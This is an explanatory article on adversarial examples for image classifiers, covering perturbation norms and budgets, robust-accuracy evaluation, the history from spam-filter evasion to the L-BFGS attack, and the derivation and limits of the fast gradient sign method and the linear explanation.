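# Adversarial examples and the fast gradient sign method: what one-step adversarial training achieves and where it fails

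## Classifiers, gradients and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. The effect is best known in image classifiers. An attacker alters the pixels of a correctly labeled photograph by amounts that a person would hardly notice, and the network then assigns a wrong label, often with high confidence. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which makes such inputs with a single gradient computation. Because FGSM needs so little computation, developers can run it throughout training and teach the network to classify the altered images correctly, which is called one-step adversarial training. To judge whether the resulting network also withstands other attacks, readers need a few definitions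 that papers in the field mostly take for granted.

### Scores, loss and two gradients

A digital image is a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, for its brightness, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Attacks treat these three values separately, so "pixel" below means a single number. A classifier is a function f that takes a list x of d numbers and returns C scores, one for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. In a neural network, the scores also depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights, usually written θ.

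Training requires a measure of how wrong a prediction is, usually the cross-entropy loss. The softmax function first turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For an image x with correct label y, the loss L(θ, x, y) is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to y. The loss is 0.11 if p is 0.9, 0.69 if p is 0.5, and 4.6 if p is 0.01. Unlike accuracy, which changes only when the top class changes, the loss varies gradually, so one can find the direction in which it rises.

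We can differentiate the loss L with respect to either the weights or the input. The gradient with respect to the weights gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. Training uses this gradient to move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the step on the next batch of images, many thousands of times. The gradient with respect to the input gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. An attacker uses this gradient to change the image so that the loss rises, and leaves the weights alone. TensorFlow's tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM* attacks a ready-made network this way.

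Backpropagation computes both gradients by applying the chain rule from the loss back through the network's layers. Anyone who can train a network can therefore also compute its input gradient, using about as much computation as one training step.

### Norms and budgets

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, and the label "dog" would then be correct. Researchers therefore limit the size of the perturbation δ, the altered image minus the original, to at most ε, the perturbation budget. This limit assumes that a change that small does not alter the true class, so it should not alter the prediction either, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

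"Size" still needs a definition, and two are common. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is its largest single component, ignoring the sign. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared components. Take an image of four grey pixels, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, together with an invented input gradient:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
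| Original image | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Perturbation | +0.03 | −0.03 | +0.01 | 0 |
| Altered image | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Input gradient | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

The ℓ∞ norm of this perturbation is 0.03. Its ℓ2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0009 + 0.0001 + 0), or about 0.044. The estimated change in the loss is the sum of each pixel's change multiplied by its gradient, or 0.036 + 0.015 + 0.003 + 0 = 0.054. This linear estimate is good for small changes but less so for larger ones, where the loss may curve.

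Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the attacker could have changed pixel 3 by three times as much, and pixel 4, which was left unchanged, by up to 0.03. The ℓ∞ norm would still be 0.03. Changing all four pixels by 0.03 raises the ℓ2 norm to 0.06. Changing a single pixel by 0.06 gives the same ℓ2 norm, but it is twice what the ℓ∞ budget allows.

The two norms differ much more in a real image, because a perturbation that moves all d pixel values by ε has an ℓ2 norm of ε√d. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of defended models, sets budgets of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm for small colour images of 3,072 values. Moving every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, well over the ℓ2 budget. An attacker who uses the whole ℓ2 budget on one value can move it by half the range from black to white, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget permits.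 Neither budget contains the other, so a model that withstands attacks under one may fail under the other. Most work on FGSM uses the ℓ∞ norm.

Real attackers do not keep to perturbation budgets. Carlini and colleagues concede that these budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them by arguing that if a model fails against small, well-defined changes, it will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones.

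### Three datasets, and what a budget looks like on them

Nearly all the figures in this field come from three collections of labelled images. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale and 28 pixels square (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, with 10,000 of them set aside for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet is much larger and closer to ordinary photography. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition built on it. The version that classifiers train on has more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016).

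Image files usually store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts the values on a scale from 0 to 1, and one step in the file becomes 1/255, or about 0.004. That makes the common ℓ∞ budgets easy to translate:

| Dataset | Values per image | Common ℓ∞ budget | Steps out of 255 | Share of the black-to-white range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.25 or 0.3 | about 64 or 77 | 25% or 30% |
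| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 8 | 3.1% |
| ImageNet | 196,608 (at 256 × 256) | 4/255 | 4 | 1.6% |

With a budget of 8/255, a mid-grey pixel value of 128 can change to anything from 120 to 136. The original and altered shades are barely distinguishable side by side, and across a photograph the change looks like faint grain at most.

A budget of 0.25 is about eight times as large as 8/255, and the changes it allows are clearly visible. Black can lighten to a dark grey of 64 and white can darken to 191. Goodfellow and colleagues justify this size for MNIST on the grounds that each pixel roughly encodes "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read the altered digits without difficulty. The same budget would be far too large for photographs. According to Carlini and colleagues, people can often still make out an MNIST digit under noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.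 High robust accuracy at 0.3 on MNIST and much lower robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 are therefore results on different tasks, and the larger ε does not mean that the MNIST task is harder.

The same budget can be written as 8/255 or 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or as 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Some early figures use other scales. Goodfellow and colleagues report an ImageNet example with ε = 0.007, which equals one step of the 8-bit file after their network's conversion of the pixels. On the 0-to-1 scale, that step would be 0.004. Their CIFAR-10 experiment uses ε = 0.1 on images rescaled to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so this value cannot be compared with 8/255 without conversion.

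### Accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Leaving the image unchanged counts as one of those perturbations, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Some papers report an attack success rate instead. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that robust accuracy and attack success rate add up to 100% for a model with perfect clean accuracy. For any other model, readers have to check which images the attack success rate includes.

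Nobody can compute the strict version for a network of useful size. Even if each of its 3,072 color values can change by at most one step up or down, a CIFAR-10 image has 3 to the power of 3,072 variants, and Croce and colleagues cite proofs that the exact problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice, researchers run an attack, a procedure that searches for a harmful perturbation, and count the images on which the attack fails. In papers, robust accuracy normally means accuracy on test inputs that a named attack has perturbed within a stated budget.

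Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the target model's weights and gradients. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on one model and applies it to another whose weights the attacker does not know. This often works because models with different architectures and training data tend to misclassify the same altered images. Evaluations should normally assume the white-box case. Carlini and colleagues justify this with an old principle of cryptography, that a defender cannot count on keeping the method secret. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give the attacker the architecture, the weights and the details of the defence, and withhold only the outcome of any random choice the model makes at test time.

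Tests on one network show how much these choices affect the result. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to resist perturbations of up to 8/255, then attacked it in several ways. Their strongest attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard multi-step method, which takes many small gradient steps while staying within the budget.

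| Attack, all at ε = 8/255 | Attacker's access | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM, computed on a copy trained only on unmodified images | transfer | 85.6% |
| FGSM, computed on an independently trained copy | transfer | 67.0% |
| FGSM | white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD with a different loss function, 30 steps | white-box | 46.8% |
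| PGD, 20 steps | white-box | 45.8% |

Every row uses the same weights and the same perturbation budget. A reader who saw only the 85.6% would conclude that the problem was nearly solved. Over CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the gap between FGSM and 20-step PGD means that the model classified at least 1,030 images correctly under FGSM even though another perturbation within the budget would have made it misclassify them.

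When an attack succeeds on an image, it produces a perturbation that anyone can check, which proves that the image is not robust. A failed attack doesn't prove that the image is robust, because the search may have missed a perturbation. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Further attacks can lower this bound but never raise it, because the perturbations already found still work, so the 46.8% in the table doesn't raise the 45.8% bound. For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues want authors to count an image as robust only if it survives every attack tried. They add that if a defence claimed 99% and later work reduced it to 80%, its accuracy is 80% and the original result was wrong.

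Certification methods give a lower bound on robustness by proving that no harmful perturbation exists around a given image. Croce and colleagues leave them out of their benchmark because this bound is often far below the true robustness, especially for networks that were not trained for certification. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that the practical work still consists of tightening the upper bound from attacks with a manageable amount of computation.

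Two checks can reveal an attack that is too weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes altering the defended model so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist within the budget, then running the original attack on it. If the attack fails to find an adversarial example there, its failure on the original model is weak evidence of robustness. A simpler check is to compare white-box and transfer results. A white-box attacker can do everything a transfer attacker can, so white-box accuracy should be lower, as it is in the table. If transferred perturbations reduce accuracy more, the white-box attack is not working properly and overestimates robust accuracy.

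Robust accuracy depends on the budget as much as on the attack. At ε = 0 it equals clean accuracy. At ε = 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. An author can get almost any figure between these two by choosing ε. Mądry and colleagues point to a paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 but tested only against FGSM. That accuracy is impossible at this budget against a competent attacker.

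## The discovery of imperceptible adversarial perturbations, 2004 to 2013

People were deliberately fooling classifiers well before anyone tried it on deep networks. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the first research on the problem to 2004, in work on spam filtering. Spammers had already learned to slip innocent words into their messages. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) worked out what an optimal spammer would do.

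### Spam filters and malware detectors

The target was naive Bayes, the usual spam filter of the time. It gives each word a score for how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and blocks the email if the total passes a threshold. The spammer wants to bring the total below the threshold with as little change as possible. In the simplest version, the spammer can only add words, and each added word counts as the same amount of change, so the best plan is to start with the words most typical of legitimate mail. The filter missed 94 of 481 unaltered spam emails. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words per email, and 408 when the spammer swapped words for synonyms.

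Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter designed to counter the attack. For each incoming email, it computes which spam messages an optimal spammer would have disguised as that email, and takes their probability into account. This filter missed 93 spam emails with added words and 164 with synonyms. But these results assume that the spammer follows exactly the strategy the filter was designed to counter. When the two sides took turns adapting in the word-adding version, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. Once spammers overused a word, the filter stopped treating it as a sign of legitimate email, so they dropped it, and it then became useful to them again.

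Because the naive Bayes score is a plain sum, an attacker can find the filter's weak spots by looking at its word list. Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. Biggio and Roli quote a 2013 study by Šrndić and Laskov, whose most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files worked on only 0.025% of the files. Šrndić and Laskov attributed this to the detector's nonlinear transformation, which they thought was hard to invert. Biggio and Roli reply that the attack was only good enough for linear classifiers, so its failure did not show how the detector would perform against an attack designed for it.

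*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; posted online in 2017) showed that such an attack needs only the input gradient. The targets were PDF malware detectors that count about 100 keywords in each file. Some were support vector machines, which separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible, and others were small neural networks. The attack lowers the detector's "malicious" score by gradient descent while keeping the changes to the file within a set limit. It only adds keywords, because removing content tends to corrupt a PDF. Five to ten additions almost always got a file past the linear detector.

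An attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute on 100 files labeled by the real detector, then attacked the substitute. Biggio and Roli claim this was the first experiment to show that adversarial examples transfer. The substitute used the same learning algorithm as the target, so the experiment did not show whether examples also transfer between different kinds of model.

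The neural networks at first seemed much more robust than the support vector machines, but the networks' scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled each file towards typical legitimate files, and many more attacks succeeded. This is an early case of what later papers call gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though changes that fool the model still exist.

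The same paper includes a small MNIST experiment in which the attack alters an image of a 3 until a linear classifier labels it 7. None of this work looked for imperceptible changes. Biggio and colleagues wanted the classifier to be confidently wrong, since a defender can adjust the threshold slightly to stop an input that only just crosses the boundary.

### Why the result on deep networks was a surprise

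*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) grew out of an attempt to find out what deep image networks had learned, according to Biggio and Roli. The researchers looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected a meaningful change, such as a different background or a differently shaped object, but the change they found was almost invisible.

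Spammers were already known to adapt to filters, but padding an email with innocent words changes its content, whereas an adversarially perturbed image looks the same to a person. Szegedy and colleagues point out that researchers had assumed a network that generalises to new photographs would also be right very close to the photographs it already classifies correctly. The networks were not obviously overfitting either, according to slides for a Carnegie Mellon reading group (*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, 2014). The slides suggest that the networks were doing exactly what they were trained to do. The training images leave large gaps around every point, and a network can score well on new images from the same source without classifying reliably in those gaps. Goodfellow (2018) dates the deep learning community's interest in such mistakes to the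 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, which also introduced the term "adversarial examples".

### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues did not fix a perturbation budget. They chose a wrong label l for an image x and searched for the smallest perturbation δ that produces it:

minimise ‖δ‖₂, subject to: the network labels x + δ as l, and every pixel of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

The condition on the label is hard to handle, because it either holds or fails and gives no direction in which to search. The attack therefore replaces it with the loss, computed for the wrong label:

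minimise c|δ| + L(θ, x + δ, l), subject to: every pixel of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

A lower loss here means that the network gives the wrong label a higher probability. The constant c sets the penalty on the perturbation's size. If c is too large, the best perturbation changes almost nothing, and the image keeps its correct label. If c is very small, the attack succeeds with a larger perturbation than it needs. The attacker therefore has to try several values in a line search. The paper describes this as a search for the minimum c that works, but in the formula as printed, the largest c that works gives the smallest perturbation. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, put the constant on the loss instead, so the minimum c is the right one to look for.

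For each value of c, Szegedy and colleagues solved the problem with box-constrained L-BFGS. This optimiser keeps every pixel in the allowed range and uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves, which lets it choose better steps than plain gradient descent. It would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima), but a neural network's loss is not convex, so a smaller perturbation than the one it finds may exist.

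The attack is slow because it has one search inside another. In Tabacof and Valle's version, the outer search starts with a tiny constant and doubles it until the attack succeeds. It then repeatedly halves the interval between the last failure and the last success until the two nearly meet. Each constant requires a separate L-BFGS run of up to 150 iterations, with at least one gradient computation per iteration. Ten constants could therefore take 1,500 gradient computations for a single image and a single wrong label, where FGSM needs one. Finding the easiest wrong label would mean repeating this for each class, which Tabacof and Valle considered too much computation on ImageNet, so they picked labels at random.

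### Success on every image

Szegedy and colleagues attacked small MNIST networks and two large ones, AlexNet and QuocNet. AlexNet had been trained on ImageNet, and QuocNet, which had about a billion weights, had learned its features from some 10 million YouTube images. In every network, they found an adversarial example close to every image they tried. They made AlexNet label a random selection of photographs, including one of a school bus, as "ostrich".

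They measured distortion as the square root of the mean squared pixel change, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The AlexNet examples averaged 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image. Fooling the MNIST networks with two hidden layers took a distortion of about 0.06, or roughly 15 steps. Changes of that size are easier to see, but the digits remain readable.

Random noise reduced accuracy far less than adversarial perturbations did. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, which makes the digits hard for a person to read, accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.063, about one sixteenth as large, reduced the accuracy of a network with two hidden layers of 200 units to 0%. The direction of a perturbation must therefore matter far more than its size.

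Linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers, were vulnerable too, so depth could not be the whole cause. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made them somewhat harder to fool. Raising the penalty ten-thousandfold increased the distortion needed to fool them from 0.062 to 0.14, but also raised the test error on unmodified digits from 7.4% to 20%.

### First evidence of transfer between different networks

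Szegedy and colleagues then tested the examples made for each MNIST model on the other models. The table shows the percentage of altered training images that each model misclassified. "100-100" and "200-200" are the sizes of the two hidden layers, and the autoencoder model classifies digits from features it learned by reconstructing images.

| Examples made for | Distortion | Linear, weak decay | 100-100 | 200-200 | Autoencoder |
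|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak decay | 0.062 | 100% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, very strong decay | 0.14 | 71.9% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| 100-100 | 0.058 | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200-200 | 0.065 | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| None (unmodified images) | 0 | 6.7% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |

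Apart from the 100% entries, most of the error rates are low. Examples made for the 100-100 network fooled the similar 200-200 network only 6.6% of the time, although examples made for the 200-200 network fooled the 100-100 network 20.3% of the time. The highest rates come from the linear model with very strong decay, but its examples also have more than twice the distortion of most others, which explains some of the difference. Still, noise of standard deviation 0.1 caused no errors in the two-hidden-layer networks, while smaller perturbations made for other models did cause some.

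Because all these models had learned from the same images, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 and trained separate networks on each. They used test images to make adversarial examples for a 100-100 network trained on the first half. Another 100-100 network, trained on the second half, misclassified these only slightly more often than unmodified test images, at 5.9% compared with 2.1%.

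They then kept the direction of each perturbation and increased its size from about 0.06 to 0.1. The second network's error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% under random noise of the same size. A minimal perturbation moves an input just past the boundary of the network it was made for. Another network's boundary may lie slightly further out, and a larger perturbation in the same direction often crosses it too. The smallest perturbation is therefore a poor choice for an attacker who only needs the attack to transfer.

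### The pocket hypothesis

Szegedy and colleagues suggested how a network can classify almost every test image correctly even though each one has an adversarial example close to it. Adversarial examples might occupy "pockets" of the input space that are extremely improbable but lie almost everywhere, which they compared to the rational numbers. There is a rational number as close as one likes to any point on the number line, yet a number picked at random from the line is almost certain to be irrational. Similarly, a test set would hardly ever contain an adversarial example and random noise would hardly ever produce one, but an optimiser could find one near any image. Szegedy and colleagues offered this only as a possible explanation and said they did not know how common adversarial examples are.

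The hypothesis fits the noise results but explains transfer poorly. If the pockets were tiny and scattered, two networks trained on different images should rarely have them in the same places. The enlarged perturbations also still fooled the original networks every time, which suggests that the harmful region does not end just past the boundary. Tabacof and Valle tested this by adding noise to 125 adversarial ImageNet images. They needed noise considerably stronger than the adversarial perturbation to leave the adversarial region completely. The adversarial images were less stable than the originals but were not isolated points. Goodfellow and colleagues had already replaced the pocket hypothesis with a linear explanation, in which whole directions are harmful.

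Many separate regions that a classifier confidently assigns to other classes may nevertheless surround each image. *Multi-attacks* (2023) found single perturbations that push more than 100 different images into arbitrarily chosen classes at once. From this, it estimates that roughly 10^100 such regions surround every image, though the estimate rests on what the paper calls a simple toy theory.

Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet can enlarge a change in its input. The bounds for the eight main layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is nearly 800,000. Small bounds would have ruled out nearby adversarial examples, but bounds this large don't prove that any exist, because a real perturbation may never be enlarged that much. The reading-group slides describe the bounds as an unpersuasive explanation for adversarial examples, because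 the bounds apply to the whole input space, while the failures happen near particular images.

### The first adversarial training

A network can be trained on adversarial examples that an optimiser finds, with their correct labels, alongside its original training data. Szegedy and colleagues tried this on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced a random part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the original training set.

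Unlike later adversarial training, the method altered the outputs of the hidden layers as well as the images. Szegedy and colleagues kept a separate pool of altered examples for each layer and used it to train all the layers above. They saw improvements only when they did this, and examples for the higher layers seemed to help more than altered images.

The network's test error fell below 1.2%. A network of the same size reached about 1.6% with weight decay alone and around 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The gap between 1.3% and 1.2% is about ten of MNIST's 10,000 test images, and the paper calls the experiments preliminary.

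These are errors on unmodified digits. Szegedy and colleagues wanted better generalisation, and they did not report how the retrained network performed under a new attack. The reading-group slides raise the possibility that the training might just have moved the adversarial examples somewhere else. Testing the idea on larger networks would have meant running L-BFGS repeatedly as the weights changed, which Goodfellow and colleagues say made adversarial training impractical at the time.

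## The fast gradient sign method and the linear explanation, 2014

The L-BFGS attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues instead fixed the maximum perturbation size ε in advance and looked for the perturbation within that limit that raises the loss most, without targeting a particular label. This problem is still hard for a neural network, so they solved an approximate version, which takes one gradient and no search.

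### Deriving the method

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with one component per pixel. For a small perturbation δ of an image with d pixel values, the first-order approximation of the loss is

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d.

The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximise the sum. An ℓ∞ budget lets every δᵢ take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the other pixels do, and the attacker can therefore maximise each product separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is −ε. Together these choices give the fast gradient sign method:

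x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The method uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a pixel with a gradient of 0.001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 1. The ℓ∞ budget allows this because it limits each pixel's change separately. The estimated rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|), which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, or ε‖g‖₁.

The earlier four-pixel image had the gradient 1.2, −0.5, 0.3, −0.1. With ε = 0.03, FGSM changes the pixels by +0.03, −0.03, +0.03 and −0.03. The estimated rise is 0.03 × 2.1 = 0.063, compared with 0.054 for the perturbation in the earlier table.

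An ℓ2 budget is shared across the pixels, so the attacker should change pixels more where the gradient is larger. The best perturbation is ε · g/‖g‖₂, which points along the gradient, and the estimated rise is ε‖g‖₂. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.06, the ℓ2 norm of the FGSM perturbation above, the attacker would change the four pixels by about +0.054, −0.022, +0.013 and −0.004, for an estimated rise of 0.080. That is more than FGSM achieves, but the first pixel moves almost twice as far as the ℓ∞ budget allows. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive both cases from one rule, in which the norm that limits the attack determines which norm of the gradient gives the estimated rise.

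### Why it is exact for logistic regression

Logistic regression is a linear classifier for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. It computes a score s = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel and w·x is the sum of each weight times its pixel. The loss, log(1 + exp(−ys)), always falls as ys rises, so the worst perturbation is the one that lowers ys most. Because the score is a weighted sum with the same weights at every point, that perturbation is −yε · sign(w), and it lowers ys by exactly ε‖w‖₁. FGSM returns the same perturbation even though the loss is curved, because the slope of the loss with respect to ys is negative everywhere.

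When a linear model separates two classes, FGSM changes all images of a class in the same pattern. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unmodified digits and 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25. With more than two classes, the pattern can differ between images of the same class, because the gradient mixes the weights of several classes in proportions that depend on the image.

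### How many small changes add up

Suppose a linear classifier takes the 784 pixels of an MNIST image as input, and each of its weights is either +0.05 or −0.05. Changing one pixel by ε = 0.25 shifts the score by 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. FGSM chooses the sign of each pixel's change so that all the shifts are in the same direction, and the total is 784 × 0.0125 = 9.8.

Random noise that moves each pixel by +0.25 or −0.25 has the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms as the FGSM perturbation, but its contributions to the score mostly cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.0125 × √784 = 0.35, which is 28 times smaller than the 9.8 change from FGSM. If the clean score is 5, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 99.3%. Noise two standard deviations in the unfavourable direction reduces this to 98.7%, while FGSM reduces it to 0.8%. This explains why Szegedy and colleagues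 had found that networks withstand random noise much larger than the perturbations that fool them.

Goodfellow and colleagues generalize the argument to weights of average magnitude m, for which the aligned perturbation shifts the score of a d-pixel image by εmd. Adding pixels increases this shift without changing the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm, so with enough pixels, even a per-pixel change too small for an 8-bit file to record could alter the label. They call this a sort of "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an image. The classifier responds to the signal that best matches its weights, even when other signals in the image are much stronger.

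Neural networks are nonlinear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because this makes them easier to train. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes positive inputs through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A maxout unit returns the largest of several linear functions. Sigmoid units are curved, but they usually operate where the curve is almost straight. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore proposed that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Others had previously speculated that extreme nonlinearity was the cause.

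### The attack's results

| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | – |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
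| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90%, so under attack most of these models do about as badly as guessing, or worse. Goodfellow and colleagues count the success of a method that takes so little computation as evidence for linearity, since FGSM works by treating the network as linear. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a step in the direction of steepest rise can raise the loss enough to push an input across the decision boundary even when the loss curves along the way and the linear estimate is inaccurate.

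The rows for the ensemble and the generative model give the results of testing two rival ideas. Averaging twelve networks trained from different random starts did not remove most adversarial examples, as it should have if they came from the quirks of individual networks. Perturbations computed for one member still gave the ensemble an error of 87.9%. The generative model failed almost completely under attack despite a clean error of only 0.88%, which is evidence against the idea that a model that also learns what digits look like would reject altered ones. Other kinds of generative training might do better.

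### The evidence for linearity

More direct evidence comes from varying ε. Goodfellow and colleagues took one image of a 4, fixed the FGSM direction, and plotted a maxout network's ten class scores as they moved the image forwards and backwards along it. The scores followed nearly straight lines with a few bends. The network classified the image correctly only in a narrow band around the original, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. This counts against the pocket hypothesis, though the plot shows only one image and one direction.

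The linear explanation could also account for why adversarial examples transfer between models. Different networks trained on the same task might all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce, so perturbations in the same directions would fool them. To test this, the researchers gave adversarial examples made for a maxout network to a shallow softmax model and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored centre. Among the examples that fooled the maxout network, the softmax model chose the same wrong class 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of that gap comes from the models' different error rates. When the softmax model and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF and maxout networks.

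The higher agreement of the linear model supports the hypothesis. Even the strongly nonlinear RBF network, however, agreed far more often than the 11% expected if two models picked among nine wrong digits at random. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that the RBF network behaves partly like a linear model, but they concede that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake. Another possible explanation for the agreement is that some digits look alike, so a damaged 4 tends to become a 9 for any classifier.

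The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM examples, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Its resistance was therefore mainly low confidence when it was wrong. On images of random Gaussian noise, the maxout network gave some digit a probability above one half 98.35% of the time, the softmax model did so 59.8% of the time, and the RBF network never did. Linear scores keep growing with distance from the training data, while an RBF unit's response falls toward zero.

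RBF networks generalise too poorly to be a practical remedy. The researchers also tried deeper networks with quadratic units, but every version nonlinear enough to resist the attack had high training error. They suspected a trade-off between ease of training and resistance to adversarial examples.

### Does vulnerability grow with the number of pixels?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the central step of the linear explanation. The shift caused by the perturbation grows with the number of pixels, but so does the clean score w·x if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. The ratio of the shift to the score, which determines whether the label changes, therefore stays constant.

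They checked this on 3s and 7s at the original 28 × 28 pixels and enlarged to 200 × 200, which multiplies the dimension by about 51. A linear support vector machine misclassified 2.7% of the digits at either size. To make it misclassify 99%, they needed perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both amount to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, and the changes were equally visible at the two sizes.

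Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a different flaw in the same step, which is that the average size of the weights shrinks as inputs are added. Developers start training with random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√d, since larger weights would make the signals grow from layer to layer. The shift ε‖w‖₁ is then proportional to ε · d · 1/√d, or ε√d, so a hundred times as many pixels would make the shift only ten times larger. They proved this scaling for a broad class of untrained ReLU networks, whatever their layout, though the proof does not cover residual networks.

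To test whether the effect survives training, they also enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels, from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256, and trained networks with the same number of weights on each size. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size, but the ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability grew with it. Increasing the perturbation budget in adversarial training weakened the dependence on image size and eventually removed it, at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall.

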